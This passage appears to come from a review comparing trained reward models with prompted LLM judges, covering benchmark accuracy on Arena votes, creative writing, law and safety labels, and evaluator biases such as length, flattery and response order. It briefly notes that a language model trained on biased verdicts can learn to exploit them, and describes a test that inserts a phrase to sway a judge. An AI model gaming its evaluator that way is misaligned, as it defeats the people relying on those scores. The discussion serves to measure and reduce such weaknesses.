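Liu and colleagues name two of the datasets they used. Skywork's own earlier collection supplied the first 80,000 pairs, and they used Preference 700K, a public collection drawn from eight sources, in the first stage. They don't list the rest, but they probably had Arena votes available, because in a separate experiment they trained one reward model on each of the popular public preference datasets, including two made up of Arena votes (about 55,000 and 100,000). The models trained on those two datasets matched 67.1% and 69.4% of the test votes, the highest results for any single dataset, but both ranked in the bottom half on the average of all seven benchmarks.

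Training on Arena votes therefore helps a model predict other Arena votes, but the benefit doesn't carry over well to other data. This could be due to the similarity of the voters, prompts and competing chatbots alone, or to some pairs appearing in both the training and test data. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

To reduce overlap with the test, Skywork removed from its main training data every pair that shared a run of 13 words with the opening prompt of any test item. That rule can't catch prompts shorter than 13 words, which are common in chatbot use. A later check covered shared runs of 5 to 13 words in the prompts and both responses. A language model reviewed the new matches and classed them all as common phrases.

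If those checks worked as described, copies of test items are unlikely to explain the scores. It is still quite possible that Skywork's models were trained on other votes from the same website, which would give them an advantage that a prompted judge doesn't have. The panel of judges reached 75.7% without that training, so a score in the high seventies is not suspicious in itself. A cautious reading is that a well-trained small model can match a good judge on this kind of vote, but should not be expected to reach 77% or 80% with another company's users. New votes from a different source would be a much better test than rechecking the old ones.

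### When the labels record correctness

RewardBench 2 measures something different, since most of its labels record which response is correct or follows the instructions. In June 2025 Malik and colleagues found that judges and large trained reward models scored almost the same overall. They prompted each judge in two ways, either to pick the best of four responses or to rate each one separately, and reported the better result.

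| Evaluator | Overall | Facts | Exact instructions | Maths | Safety | Staying on topic | Several right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge | 77.2 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 81.1 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| QRM-Gemma-2, trained, 27 billion | 76.7 | 78.5 | 37.2 | 69.9 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 83.2 |
| INF-ORM, trained, 70 billion | 76.5 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| Claude Opus 4, judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
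| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judge | 75.4 | 73.3 | 54.4 | 75.0 | 90.3 | 92.1 | 67.2 |
| URM-LLaMA-3.1, trained, 8 billion | 73.9 | 68.8 | 45.0 | 63.9 | 91.8 | 97.6 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4.1, judge | 72.3 | 82.9 | 39.7 | 65.2 | 87.3 | 73.4 | 85.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge | 67.7 | 65.3 | 46.9 | 53.4 | 88.1 | 83.1 | 69.7 |

The overall scores hide large differences. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about ten points higher than any trained model in the table at telling whether a response had followed an exact instruction, but Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 had no such advantage. The trained models were better on safety, and several were better at spotting responses that had drifted off topic.

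Gemini 2.5 Pro's result is hard to trust because it scored nearly 28 points below the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics, which is not a believable difference in ability. The prompt or the way the software parsed its verdicts probably lowered its score, and a less obvious problem of this kind could affect any of the judges.

A small trained model took the lead within weeks. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 84.1 overall and 66.2 on exact instructions, so an evaluator can do well on that part without writing anything. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 78.2 overall, ahead of every judge in the table, but only 49.1 on exact instructions.

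A high score on correctness is a poor predictor of agreement with voters. QRM-Gemma-2 ranked second on RewardBench 2 in June 2025, but when Liu and colleagues tested it, it matched only 52.3% of Arena votes, barely above the 50% expected by chance. GPT-4o scored lower on RewardBench 2, at 64.9, but matched 67.7% of the votes.

The correctness half of Frick and colleagues' benchmark shows the same split among trained models. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B matched fewer votes than the length rule, but it picked working code over broken code 74% of the time, more than any other evaluator they tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best judges at matching votes, picked the working code 54% of the time.

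### Newer judges on newer votes

The judges in these comparisons date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, apart from a few in Skywork's panel. Results for later judges are harder to compare. In a January 2026 paper mainly about correcting a judge's win rates, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and the much older GPT-4o-mini predict more recent Arena votes. Each vote compared Claude Opus 4 with one of three other models. The table gives the average of each judge's accuracy on votes for Claude and its accuracy on the remaining votes, so guessing scores 50%.

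| Claude Opus 4 against | GPT-5.2 (%) | GPT-4o-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 66 |
| Qwen3-235B | 57 | 57 |

Each figure comes from only 41 to 49 votes, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the figures don't establish that GPT-4o-mini is the better judge. But the newer model doesn't show the large improvement that its other abilities might suggest. The chatbots it was comparing were also better, and a choice between two excellent responses depends more on the voter.

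Claude Opus 4.6 did better in Lee and colleagues' test, but that test used votes about early chatbots, whose responses probably differed more in quality. Neither study compared a language model judge with a trained reward model on the same votes. The tables from 2024 and 2025 can't show whether a judge from late 2026 would beat the best small reward model.

### What training data and size contribute

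Comparing Skywork's 2024 and 2025 models comes close to isolating the effect of training data. Both used Llama 3.1 8B and the same kind of loss, but the 2024 model matched about 62% of Arena votes and the 2025 model matched 77.3%. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with Arena votes, and the developers also changed a few training settings.

Extra parameters had a smaller effect. The 70-billion-parameter Athene model scored two points higher than the 8-billion one. In Skywork's Qwen3 series, a model 13 times larger scored 5.3 points higher. InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than its 7-billion one. For a developer with a limited budget, better preference pairs are likely to help more than a larger model.

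### What writing out a judgement contributes

*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) compares the two forms of output more directly. The researchers trained two reward models from Llama 3.2 3B on the same 40,500 human-labelled pairs. One scores each response. The other reads both responses, writes out its reasoning and then picks the better one. This second model did clearly better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

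This is the right kind of experiment, but the two models differed in more than writing. The model that writes was also trained on the human annotators' explanations, while the scoring model was trained only on which response had won. The model that writes could also compare the responses side by side. A third model, trained to write reasons without any human examples, would help to show which of these differences mattered.

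Both tests also reward finding mistakes, and neither uses ordinary votes. Results collected by Liu and colleagues suggest that writing out reasoning before judging helps much less with predicting votes. J1-Llama-70B, a generative reward model, scored 72.9 on the correctness half of Frick and colleagues' benchmark, against 64.4 for INF-ORM, a scoring model of the same size. On Arena votes they were only about two points apart, at 66.3% and 64.2%. Taking the majority verdict from 32 runs of J1 raised its score on the votes to only 67.0%. The two models had different training data, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

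Skywork's panel of judges fits the same pattern. It scored higher than the company's 8-billion-parameter Llama model on correctness (89.6 to 83.4) but lower on votes (75.7% to 77.3%).

Wang and colleagues then used their two models as rewards in reinforcement learning, and the advantage of writing an explanation before judging mostly disappeared. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat test with an LLM judge, the language model trained with the scoring model won 30.5% of comparisons and the one trained with the generative model won 31.4%. The usual way to get a reward from a generative model is to use the probability it assigns to the letter A or B. But once the model has written several sentences explaining why A is better, it is almost certain to answer A, so the reward is nearly the same whether A is slightly better or much better.

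Their remedy is to score responses by counting wins. The language model generates eight responses to a prompt, the reward model compares them with one another, and each response gets 0.1 for every other response it beats. This raised the result on AlpacaEval 2 from 31.4% to 36.4% with no change to the reward model. A generative reward model can thus judge pairs well and still produce poor scores, if the method of converting its judgments into numbers loses the difference between a narrow preference and a clear one.

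### Preferences that are hard to write down

An LLM judge needs a criterion in words, and general helpfulness is difficult to describe. In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) had a language model turn 20 preference pairs into written rules. The approach worked well for specialised subjects such as code. On Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, the rules scored 0.55, where chance is 0.50, while a model trained on about 1,000 pairs scored 0.70. The trained model had far more data, but giving the rule-writing model up to 50 pairs did not steadily improve the results on these dialogues.

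The two LLM judges in that study also gave opposite results on general helpfulness. Krishnan and colleagues compared responses generated under the written rules with responses from the trained model. In what appears to be the same set-up, one judge preferred the responses generated under the rules 29% of the time and the other 58%.

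## What training on one kind of judgement gains and loses

A model trained on one kind of human judgement usually predicts further judgements of that kind a little better than the best prompted judge does. This advantage can shrink or disappear when the writers, the readers or the criterion change. On legal questions, which depend more on knowledge than taste, large prompted judges do better even without such a change.

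Four studies compared a specially trained model with prompted judges on new items. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, used upvotes on short stories. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used professional writers' edits of AI text. The annotators behind *LLMAdBench* chose where they would rather see an advertisement in a chatbot's response. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, used votes on web applications. The scores are accuracies in per cent:

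| Study | Source of test labels | Test size | Trained model | Best prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | Reddit upvotes | 2,480 pairs | 78 (8 billion) | 73 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Mostly professional writers | 4,729 pairs | 74.3 (0.4 billion) | 64.3 (o3) |
| *LLMAdBench*, labelled ads | Annotators | Part of 18,576 judgements | 50.5 (8 billion) | 48.1 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
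| *LLMAdBench*, unlabelled ads | Annotators | Part of the same set | 55.8 (8 billion) | 50.3 (GPT-5.4) |
| Chi and colleagues | Users' votes | 6,858 pairs | About 70 (9 billion) | 69.1 (Gemini 3 Flash) |

### Upvotes on short stories

The stories in *LitBench* come from a Reddit forum where people post short fiction in reply to a prompt and readers upvote what they like. Upvotes are a crude measure of preference because older posts have had longer to collect them, so Fein and colleagues paired two stories only if the newer one had far more votes. Because the longer story won 65% of these pairs, they removed pairs until length did not predict the winner. The 43,827 training pairs come from before 2023 and the test pairs from 2023 onwards.

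This filtering mattered more than the number of pairs. The researchers also trained a 1-billion-parameter model on hundreds of thousands of less carefully chosen pairs. Its accuracy levelled off at about 65% without the timing rule. When they applied that rule but did not balance for length, accuracy levelled off at about 70% and the model strongly favoured longer stories.

Comparing models of the same size shows most clearly what training adds. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters matched 58% of the labels as a prompted judge and 78% as a trained reward model. The prompted judge also wrote an explanation, while the reward model gave a score, but the explanation probably wasn't why the prompted judge did worse. Another trained model, which wrote only the letter A or B, did about as well as the reward model.

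Training models to explain their reasoning before judging lowered accuracy to 72%, slightly below prompted Claude. Fein and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning adds noise to judgements of story quality. Alternatively, the models may have learned GPT-4.1's mistakes along with its reasoning, since GPT-4.1 wrote the explanations in the training data and matched only 70% of the labels as a judge.

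In a follow-up test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the trained model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Forty-six crowd workers preferred its best story 57% of the time and its worst 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance, so the trained model still has the advantage, but 57% is weak when the choice is between the best and worst of 64 stories. The model was trained on human-written fiction rated by Reddit users, and much of its accuracy seems to have depended on having similar stories and raters.

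### Professional edits of AI text

Chakrabarty and colleagues started from 1,282 machine-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited to remove clichés, redundancy and similar faults. In the training data, each edited version counts as better than its original, which gives a preference pair without anyone having to compare the two. The writers had also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing.

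A ModernBERT encoder trained on only about 1,000 of these paragraphs scored highest on the whole benchmark. The best of several 70-billion-parameter Llama models trained on the same material averaged 70.2%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers updated all the encoder's weights but trained only a small adjustment to Llama's. Giving GPT-4o five examples in its prompt raised its score from 40.9% to 54.3%, but more examples didn't help.

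The benchmark average gives equal weight to five very different test sets. The table adds the scores of Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text:

| Pairs | Number | Trained encoder | o3 | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writing and AI writing | 1,120 | 99.8 | 67.7 | 100.0 |
| Long stories by people and by AI | 144 | 80.6 | 85.4 | 72.6 |
| AI paragraphs and edited versions | 1,206 | 72.6 | 41.4 | 56.5 |
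| Celebrated authors and students imitating them | 300 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 47.3 |
| AI responses with Chatbot Arena votes | 1,959 | 51.0 | 59.6 | 48.4 |
| Average | 4,729 | 74.3 | 64.3 | 65.0 |

Pangram got every pair in the first row right without measuring quality, because the human text is always the preferred one in those pairs. The encoder may be doing something similar, since the better paragraph in its training pairs was always the one a person had worked on.

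The third row uses paragraphs from the same collection as the training data. Without the first and third rows, the encoder averages 66.3% and o3 averages 70.8%. So the encoder's ten-point lead comes entirely from detecting human involvement and from judging the kind of edit it was trained on. On ordinary Arena votes, its accuracy was about chance. Professional editors and chatbot users apparently want different things in writing.

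A separate experiment gives better evidence that the encoder learned something about quality. Language models drafted 100 texts and produced 20 edited versions of each, from which the encoder chose the best. Nine professional writers ranked that choice against the first draft and a randomly chosen edit. The encoder's choice had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. No person had written any of these texts, so the encoder couldn't have done well by recognising human writing.

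Larger gaps between two scores predicted preferences more reliably. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less on the ten-point scale, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points.

*LitBench* and the edited paragraphs concern overall quality. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) tests the narrower question of whether a response meets detailed writing requirements. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for this scored 94.6 on a correlation measure, and human annotators scored 95.7. A prompted model of the same size scored 85.4 and one with 72 billion parameters scored 93.6, so training raised the score about as much as making the judge ten times larger.

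### General reward models and literary taste

Most people who download a reward model have no labels to train it on. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing models predict literary preferences they were not trained on. Their WritingPreferenceBench has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in eight genres, from poetry to product manuals. The team first removed responses with factual errors, bad grammar or obvious failures to follow the prompt. Three trained annotators then scored each response for creativity, and at least two had to agree on which response in a pair was better.

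Seven reward models averaged 58.2% and fourteen prompted judges averaged 53.9%. Neither figure is far above chance, and the reward models' average combines two groups with quite different results:

| Evaluators | English (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Four models that output only a score | 46.8 to 62.6 | 51.2 to 55.6 |
| RM-R1, built on DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1, built on DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | 62.5 | 62.6 |
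| RM-R1, built on Qwen2.5 7B | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| Best prompted judge in each language | 68.7 | 62.7 |

The models that output only a score averaged 52.7%, slightly below the prompted judges. RM-R1 is a family of generative reward models. Ying and colleagues report 81.8% accuracy for generative reward models, but that is one model's result in English. The three models average about 65% across both languages.

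They conclude that judging creative quality may require written reasoning. The evidence for this is thin, because another RM-R1 model of the same size scored close to chance in Chinese, and o3, which also reasons before answering, matched only 48.1% of the English labels. Something else must therefore explain the Qwen2.5 version's good result, perhaps its base model or training data.

Scores also varied widely between genres. A score-only model built for mathematics got 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing, while another, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model from 2024, got 81.8% on the same poetry. These differences are less dramatic than they look, because there were probably only 11 Chinese poetry pairs. All but one of the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one-eleventh, so the two models would have got two and nine pairs right. The two models' English results are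 identical in seven of the eight genres, most likely because of a copying error.

On English scripts, thirteen of the fourteen prompted judges chose the annotators' favourite less than half the time, with an average of about 32%. Random guessing would rarely produce this result. The scores are consistent with a set of only 23 pairs, so a few unusual scripts could have lowered all the judges' scores, but the judges seem to share preferences that differ from the annotators'.

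### Where to put an advertisement

In *LLMAdBench*, the two responses in each pair differ only in whether the advertisement appears before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Annotators answered six questions about each pair, such as which version reads more naturally and which they prefer overall, and could call a tie on any of them. With three possible answers, random guessing scores about 33%.

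Before training, Qwen3 8B matched 40.3% of the judgements about labelled advertisements and 36.5% of those about unlabelled ones, fewer than any of the eight frontier judges did. After training on other conversations from the same dataset, it matched more than any of them did.

People preferred advertisements labelled as sponsored at the very end, but unlabelled ones late in the answer itself, a pattern that a judge might not infer from a prompt. All but one of the prompted judges preferred the end in both cases, often too strongly. In a model that divides preference among the four positions, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the end 85% of the total for labelled advertisements, while people gave it 36%. The judges' mismatch with people on the best position for unlabelled advertisements fits the larger gain from training on them.

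Some of the gain may come from learning how often annotators call a tie, which is information a prompted judge lacks. A prompt describing the annotators' habits might also close part of the gap.

### Votes on web applications

Chi and colleagues used votes from Code Arena, where users ask two hidden models to build the same website and choose the better result. They trained a reward model with 9 billion parameters on 20,160 votes and tested it on later votes, from July 2026. The test websites were therefore newer and more advanced than the training websites, as would happen if a company trained a model once and kept using it.

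The trained model's lead over Gemini 3 Flash shrank when both had more evidence. When they saw only the code, Gemini matched 65.6% of votes, and the trained model scored 2.5 to 4 points higher. Adding a recording of an AI agent clicking through each website raised Gemini to 69.1%, within one or two points of the trained model, which gained less from the recording. Both of the language model judges tested, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, are inexpensive, so a stronger judge might outperform the trained model.

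Model size made little difference in an additional test on games. Trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters both scored 70.2%, and one with 27 billion scored 71.4%. Replacing the agent's recordings with those of a weaker agent had a larger effect, lowering all three models' scores by about three points even though the games and votes stayed the same.

### Prompted judges lead on law

*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 pairs of responses to Chinese legal tasks, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Legal annotators wrote a rubric for each task, then fixed rules or a proprietary language model scored the responses. An annotator checked each pair, and the team kept only those on which the annotator agreed with the automatic score. When human annotators rechecked a sample without seeing the earlier labels, they agreed with one another about 80%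 of the time.

| Evaluator | Kind | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Prompted | 86.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | Prompted | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM | Trained, writes its judgement | 78.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | Trained, outputs a score | 78.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | Prompted | 75.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Trained, outputs a score | 70.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted | 67.4 |

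Claude leads every trained model by more than eight points, which is more than most of the gains from training in the other studies. But Skywork's two models, trained on a very broad mix of preferences, scored 2.4 and 3.5 points above prompted versions of the same base models, so preference training didn't make the small models worse. The large judges most likely win because they know more law.

The base model mattered more than the training here. Skywork's Llama version was well ahead of its Qwen3 version on Arena votes but seven points behind on Chinese law, probably because Qwen3 learned from far more Chinese text.

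The labelling method may also favour prompted judges. A language model proposed many of the labels and people could only accept or reject them, so the test lacks pairs on which people and language models disagree.

*LEGALREWARDBENCH* then trained its own legal reward models on about 39,000 pairs, mostly from law examinations. GPT-5.2, which was shown the correct answers, labelled the pairs.

| Method | Qwen3 8B (%) | Qwen2.5 7B (%) |
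|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Trained to output a score | 73.0 | 72.6 |
| Trained to write its judgement | 79.0 | 70.8 |
| Prompted, with the correct answer supplied | 82.3 | 71.1 |

Training the base models to output only a score helped the weaker one and hurt the stronger one, perhaps because the stronger one had less to learn from these labels and more ability to lose. Losing step-by-step reasoning can't explain this result, because prompted Qwen3 8B did slightly better with its reasoning mode switched off.

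Putting the correct answer in the prompt raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy more than either kind of training did, and raised Claude Opus 4.7's to 91.8%. The researchers recommend prompting a strong general model for legal work. This is sensible where a reference answer exists, as it often does in law, but it doesn't help much with judging short stories.

Accuracy on the benchmark also predicted how useful an evaluator was in practice. When ten evaluators each chose the best of four legal answers, ranking them by the scores of the answers they chose gave almost the same order as the benchmark. The differences in score were small, though. Claude Opus 4.5's choices raised the average from 51.0 to 54.3, and those of Skywork's Qwen3 version raised it to 52.4.

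### How the judges of 2023 failed outside their own tests

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested how well four open judges from 2023 handled unfamiliar material: JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus. Their developers had trained each one on a different collection of judgements and reported results close to those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

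The researchers also trained their own models on each collection. These included Vicuna, a language model with 7 billion parameters that wrote out its verdict, and a DeBERTa classifier about a twentieth of that size.

| Test set | Source of labels | DeBERTa | Vicuna | GPT-4, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, accuracy (%) | GPT-4 | 81.3 | 82.4 | 84.2 |
| PandaLM, accuracy (%) | People | 72.3 | 72.4 | 75.8 |
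| Auto-J, agreement (%) | People | 31.7 | 47.6 | 56.9 |
| Prometheus, correlation | GPT-4 | 0.835 | 0.826 | 0.742 |

DeBERTa matched the much larger Vicuna on three of the four tests. It fell far behind on Auto-J, probably because many of the items in that test exceed its 512-token limit. Only two of the tests measure agreement with people. GPT-4 produced the labels for the other two. On one of these, Prometheus, the small models matched the labels better than a prompted version of GPT-4 did, because they had learned the patterns of that particular round of labelling.

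The trained judges did much worse on LLMBar. On its four sets of misleading pairs, where the wrong response looks better, DeBERTa scored between 26.9% and 55.3%, and GPT-4 between 64.2% and 76.6%. A score far below 50% is worse than guessing and means that the classifier usually preferred the wrong response.

DeBERTa still did better than all four released judges on every misleading set. Huang and colleagues suggest that training a model to write fluent text also biases its judgements toward fluent text. An encoder such as DeBERTa isn't trained to write, so it would avoid this source of bias. But a bias toward polished answers explains only part of DeBERTa's errors, since it scored only 62% on LLMBar's ordinary pairs, which contain no deliberate trap, while GPT-4 scored 93.5%.

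Changing the form of the question also caused failures. Prometheus had learned to grade one response at a time. When asked to choose between two, it gave the right verdict on only 25% of JudgeLM's pairs. It reached 54% when it graded each response separately and the researchers compared the grades. On MT-Bench's two-turn conversations, the four judges, all trained on single turns, scored between 49% and 55%, while GPT-4 scored 67%.

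New instructions often had no effect on the trained judges. JudgeLM and PandaLM produced their usual output even when the prompt told them to explain their reasons first. Auto-J judged factual errors in answers correctly 58.3% of the time with a prompt about facts and 59.6% with its usual prompt about general quality. But a prompt about safety raised its accuracy on a safety test from 72% to 87%. Worked examples in the prompt made some trained judges much worse, but they also lowered GPT-4's score on PandaLM's test by eleven points, so the problem isn't limited to trained judges.

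### Whether a trained judge is only a classifier

Huang and colleagues conclude from these results that fine-tuning turns a judge into a "task-specific classifier". They mean that the model now just reproduces one set of labels in one format, and that its general knowledge and ability to follow instructions no longer have much influence on its verdicts.

Their best evidence is how closely the trained models' scores agree. On the Prometheus test, DeBERTa's scores correlated at 0.95 with those of the Vicuna model that writes, and at 0.98 with those of a Vicuna model that outputs only a score. All three models' scores correlated at about 0.63 with GPT-4's. The trained models differed in size, architecture and output, but gave almost the same scores because they had learned from the same data.

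The four judges from 2023 had narrow training, so their failures don't show that every trained judge must fail the same way. Later models suggest that, with broader data, even a small model that only outputs a score can learn not to favour polished errors. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on far more varied data, scored 86.5% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, which, much like LLMBar, tests whether a judge can reject a polished but wrong answer.

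However, broad training doesn't let a user change the criterion. On the writing requirements in *From Coarse to Fine*, Skywork's Llama and Qwen3 models scored 75.4 and 82.5 on the correlation measure. Both did worse than the prompted 7-billion-parameter model and much worse than the specialist.

An older Skywork model is similarly limited at judging literary writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that it scored 93% on RewardBench but 60.5% on their writing benchmark. On the benchmark's pairs of celebrated authors and student imitators, it scored only 34%.

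A score-only reward model can therefore fairly be called a "task-specific classifier", as long as the task can be broad. More varied training data lets the model work on a wider range of material, but it doesn't let the user change the criterion. A generative reward model can in principle take a new criterion from its prompt. However, the judges of 2023 also generated text and mostly failed to follow such prompts, so a buyer should test this ability before relying on it.

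### Encoders trained on the verdicts of safety judges

Small classifiers can also learn from automatic judges when human labels are scarce. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained two encoders from the ModernBERT family to recognise harmful responses, using 563,216 responses labelled by a majority vote of seven automatic judges. The judges often disagreed (kappa 0.23), so a label of "harmful" could mean that only four of the seven judges had chosen it.

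The researchers tested the encoders on 42,899 responses to prompts from two other safety benchmarks. F1 combines the two percentages in the table and is low if either of them is low:

| Evaluator | Harmful cases caught (%) | Warnings that were correct (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompted judge | 79.2 | 74.3 | 0.77 |
| Encoder, 150 million parameters | 57.8 | 51.9 | 0.55 |
| Encoder, 400 million parameters | 85.4 | 30.4 | 0.45 |
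| Claude Haiku 4.5 with a general prompt | 99.4 | 19.0 | 0.32 |

The encoders did better than some prompted judges and much worse than others, so the choice of prompt matters as much as the choice between an encoder and a language model. The larger encoder missed fewer harmful cases than the smaller one, but about seven in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Both encoders received only the final message and response, so they could miss harm that built up over a conversation.

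It isn't clear what the test labels measure. Jeon and colleagues took them from the benchmarks, where they describe the prompt, not the response. A safe refusal of a dangerous request could therefore be labelled harmful, and an evaluator that correctly judged it safe would be marked wrong. The published percentages also imply that only about 5% of the test cases were labelled harmful, which is surprisingly few for benchmarks about dangerous requests.

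On a subset where the automatic judges largely agreed, F1 rose to 0.80 for the smaller encoder and 0.89 for the larger. The researchers take this as a sign that noisy labels limit the scores more than the encoders do. But the encoders had learned to copy a vote among those same judges, so they were bound to do better where the judges agreed. The study did not collect human judgements of whether the responses were harmful.

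## Biases of each kind of evaluator

An evaluator is biased when a feature that shouldn't matter, such as padding or the order of the responses, pushes its verdicts in one direction. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over many pairs, but biases don't, and a language model trained on the verdicts can learn to exploit them.

When an evaluator is measured by its agreement with people, its preference for longer responses is an error only where it exceeds theirs. Voters on Chatbot Arena chose the longer response about 60% of the time, and an evaluator that favours longer responses as much as they do, in the same cases, predicts their votes correctly. A developer who cares more about correct answers than popular ones may still want to remove this preference, but people's votes are then no longer the right test of the evaluator.

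In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) separate bias from ignorance by counting only pairs that a judge gets right at first. They then add an irrelevant feature and see whether the verdict changes. For example, a judge may correctly choose the answer that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, but switch to the wrong answer once that answer cites an invented textbook. They tested 11 judges that generate text and 7 reward models that output scores on the same 12 features, and both kinds showed substantial biases. However, a language model discarded altered pairs if the added feature changed which answer it preferred. If that model shared a bias with the judges, the test would miss the most persuasive cases.

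### Length and formatting

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) compared both kinds of evaluator with people on the same pairs of answers. GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. It first added the feature, then removed it in a second rewrite, so both versions had been through the same model and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, as did four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork's 2024 data, and three prompted judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

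People chose the padded version in 33.7% of pairs and the reward models in 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. The reward models' strongest preference was for lists, which they chose 89.5% of the time, but people chose them about as often, so this wasn't a bias at all. (The published prompt for removing lists is a copy of the one for removing flattery. If the researchers really used it, the list result is unreliable.)

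The prompted judges' preferences also differed from people's, most of all on length and vagueness. The judges chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time and the reward models slightly less often than people.

Individual human labels in this study are weak, because the published agreement rate for length implies that about five in six majorities were two votes to one. Overall rates such as 33.7% are therefore more reliable than counts of how often a model contradicted the majority on single pairs.

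Chatbot Arena voters usually chose the longer response, but people shown the same answer with and without padding usually chose the shorter version. People probably like what longer answers tend to contain, such as an extra example or a step that the shorter answer left out, while the reward models seem to have learned to reward length itself.

Training data explains part of this. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the pairs used to train the reward models. When only one response was a list, annotators had preferred it 65.5% of the time. A model that learned this rate exactly would score a list ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64 points, higher than an otherwise equal response. That gap correctly represents the 65.5% probability, but an evaluator picks whichever response scores higher, so it would pick the list every time.

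Annotators chose the response with jargon in 54.4% of the training pairs where only one response had it, perhaps because technical terms often accompany expert answers. When the content was held constant, people mostly disliked jargon. Because jargon and expertise go together in the training pairs, the reward model can't easily tell which one people wanted.

A prompted judge has not been trained to evaluate responses on such a set of pairs, but its earlier training on human preferences probably gave it similar biases. A reward model trained on a judge's labels also picks up the judge's biases. If the labels came from a judge that chose flattery in 80% of these pairs, the reward model would learn to score flattery higher, although the people in this study were evenly split.

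*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an attractive style can lead an evaluator to overlook a factual error. For each question, it includes a right and a wrong answer in each of three styles: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with headings and lists. In the chat section, the short answers average 40 tokens and the most elaborate ones more than 400. Comparing every right answer with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per question. The right answer has the more elaborate style in three "easy" comparisons, the same style in three "normal" ones, and the less elaborate style in three "hard" ones.

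In one example, a reward model gave a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement", which made the sentence wrong, lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a few words to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66, above that of the correct one.

Skywork's 2024 reward model scored only 46.6% on the hard comparisons, slightly worse than guessing. The company's 8-billion-parameter models from 2025 did much better.

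*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared the decision model Jev with GPT-6. Jev was within about two points of GPT-6 on chat quality, but 13.5 points behind on RM-Bench pairs whose wrong answer was more elaborate. Jev's confidence was also a weaker guide to its errors on those pairs. The chance that a wrong verdict had lower confidence than a right one was 0.76, compared with 0.84 when the styles matched. Some of the accuracy gap may reflect a difference in knowledge rather than a bias toward elaborate answers, since an evaluator that can't spot the error can judge only by style.

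### Position

A reward model that scores each response separately can't have position bias, because its input never includes the other response and swapping the two leaves both scores unchanged. PairRM, TinyRM, decision models and LLM judges comparing two responses take both as input together, so the order can affect their results.

A trained model of this type can learn a position bias towards the first response if the preferred response comes first in most of its training pairs. Developers can avoid this by shuffling the pairs, as PairRM's did. Users of a prompted judge can't change its training data, so they usually have it judge each pair in both orders.

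Position bias can be small in current models. When Li and colleagues reversed the order of the responses, Jev changed its verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs, or 5%. GPT-6 was the most consistent judge they tested. Only three of Jev's 95 changes came with a confidence of 0.9 or more, so order mostly affected close calls. Some of the changes may also have been noise. They show a bias only if they favour one position. Position bias was a bigger problem for the open-weight judges that Mukherjee and Sitaram tested.

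Text inserted between two responses can also bias a judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* includes a test that inserts a phrase like "wait, let me think" after the first response. A judge may then prefer the second response because it reads as a correction of the first.

### Its own text and text like it

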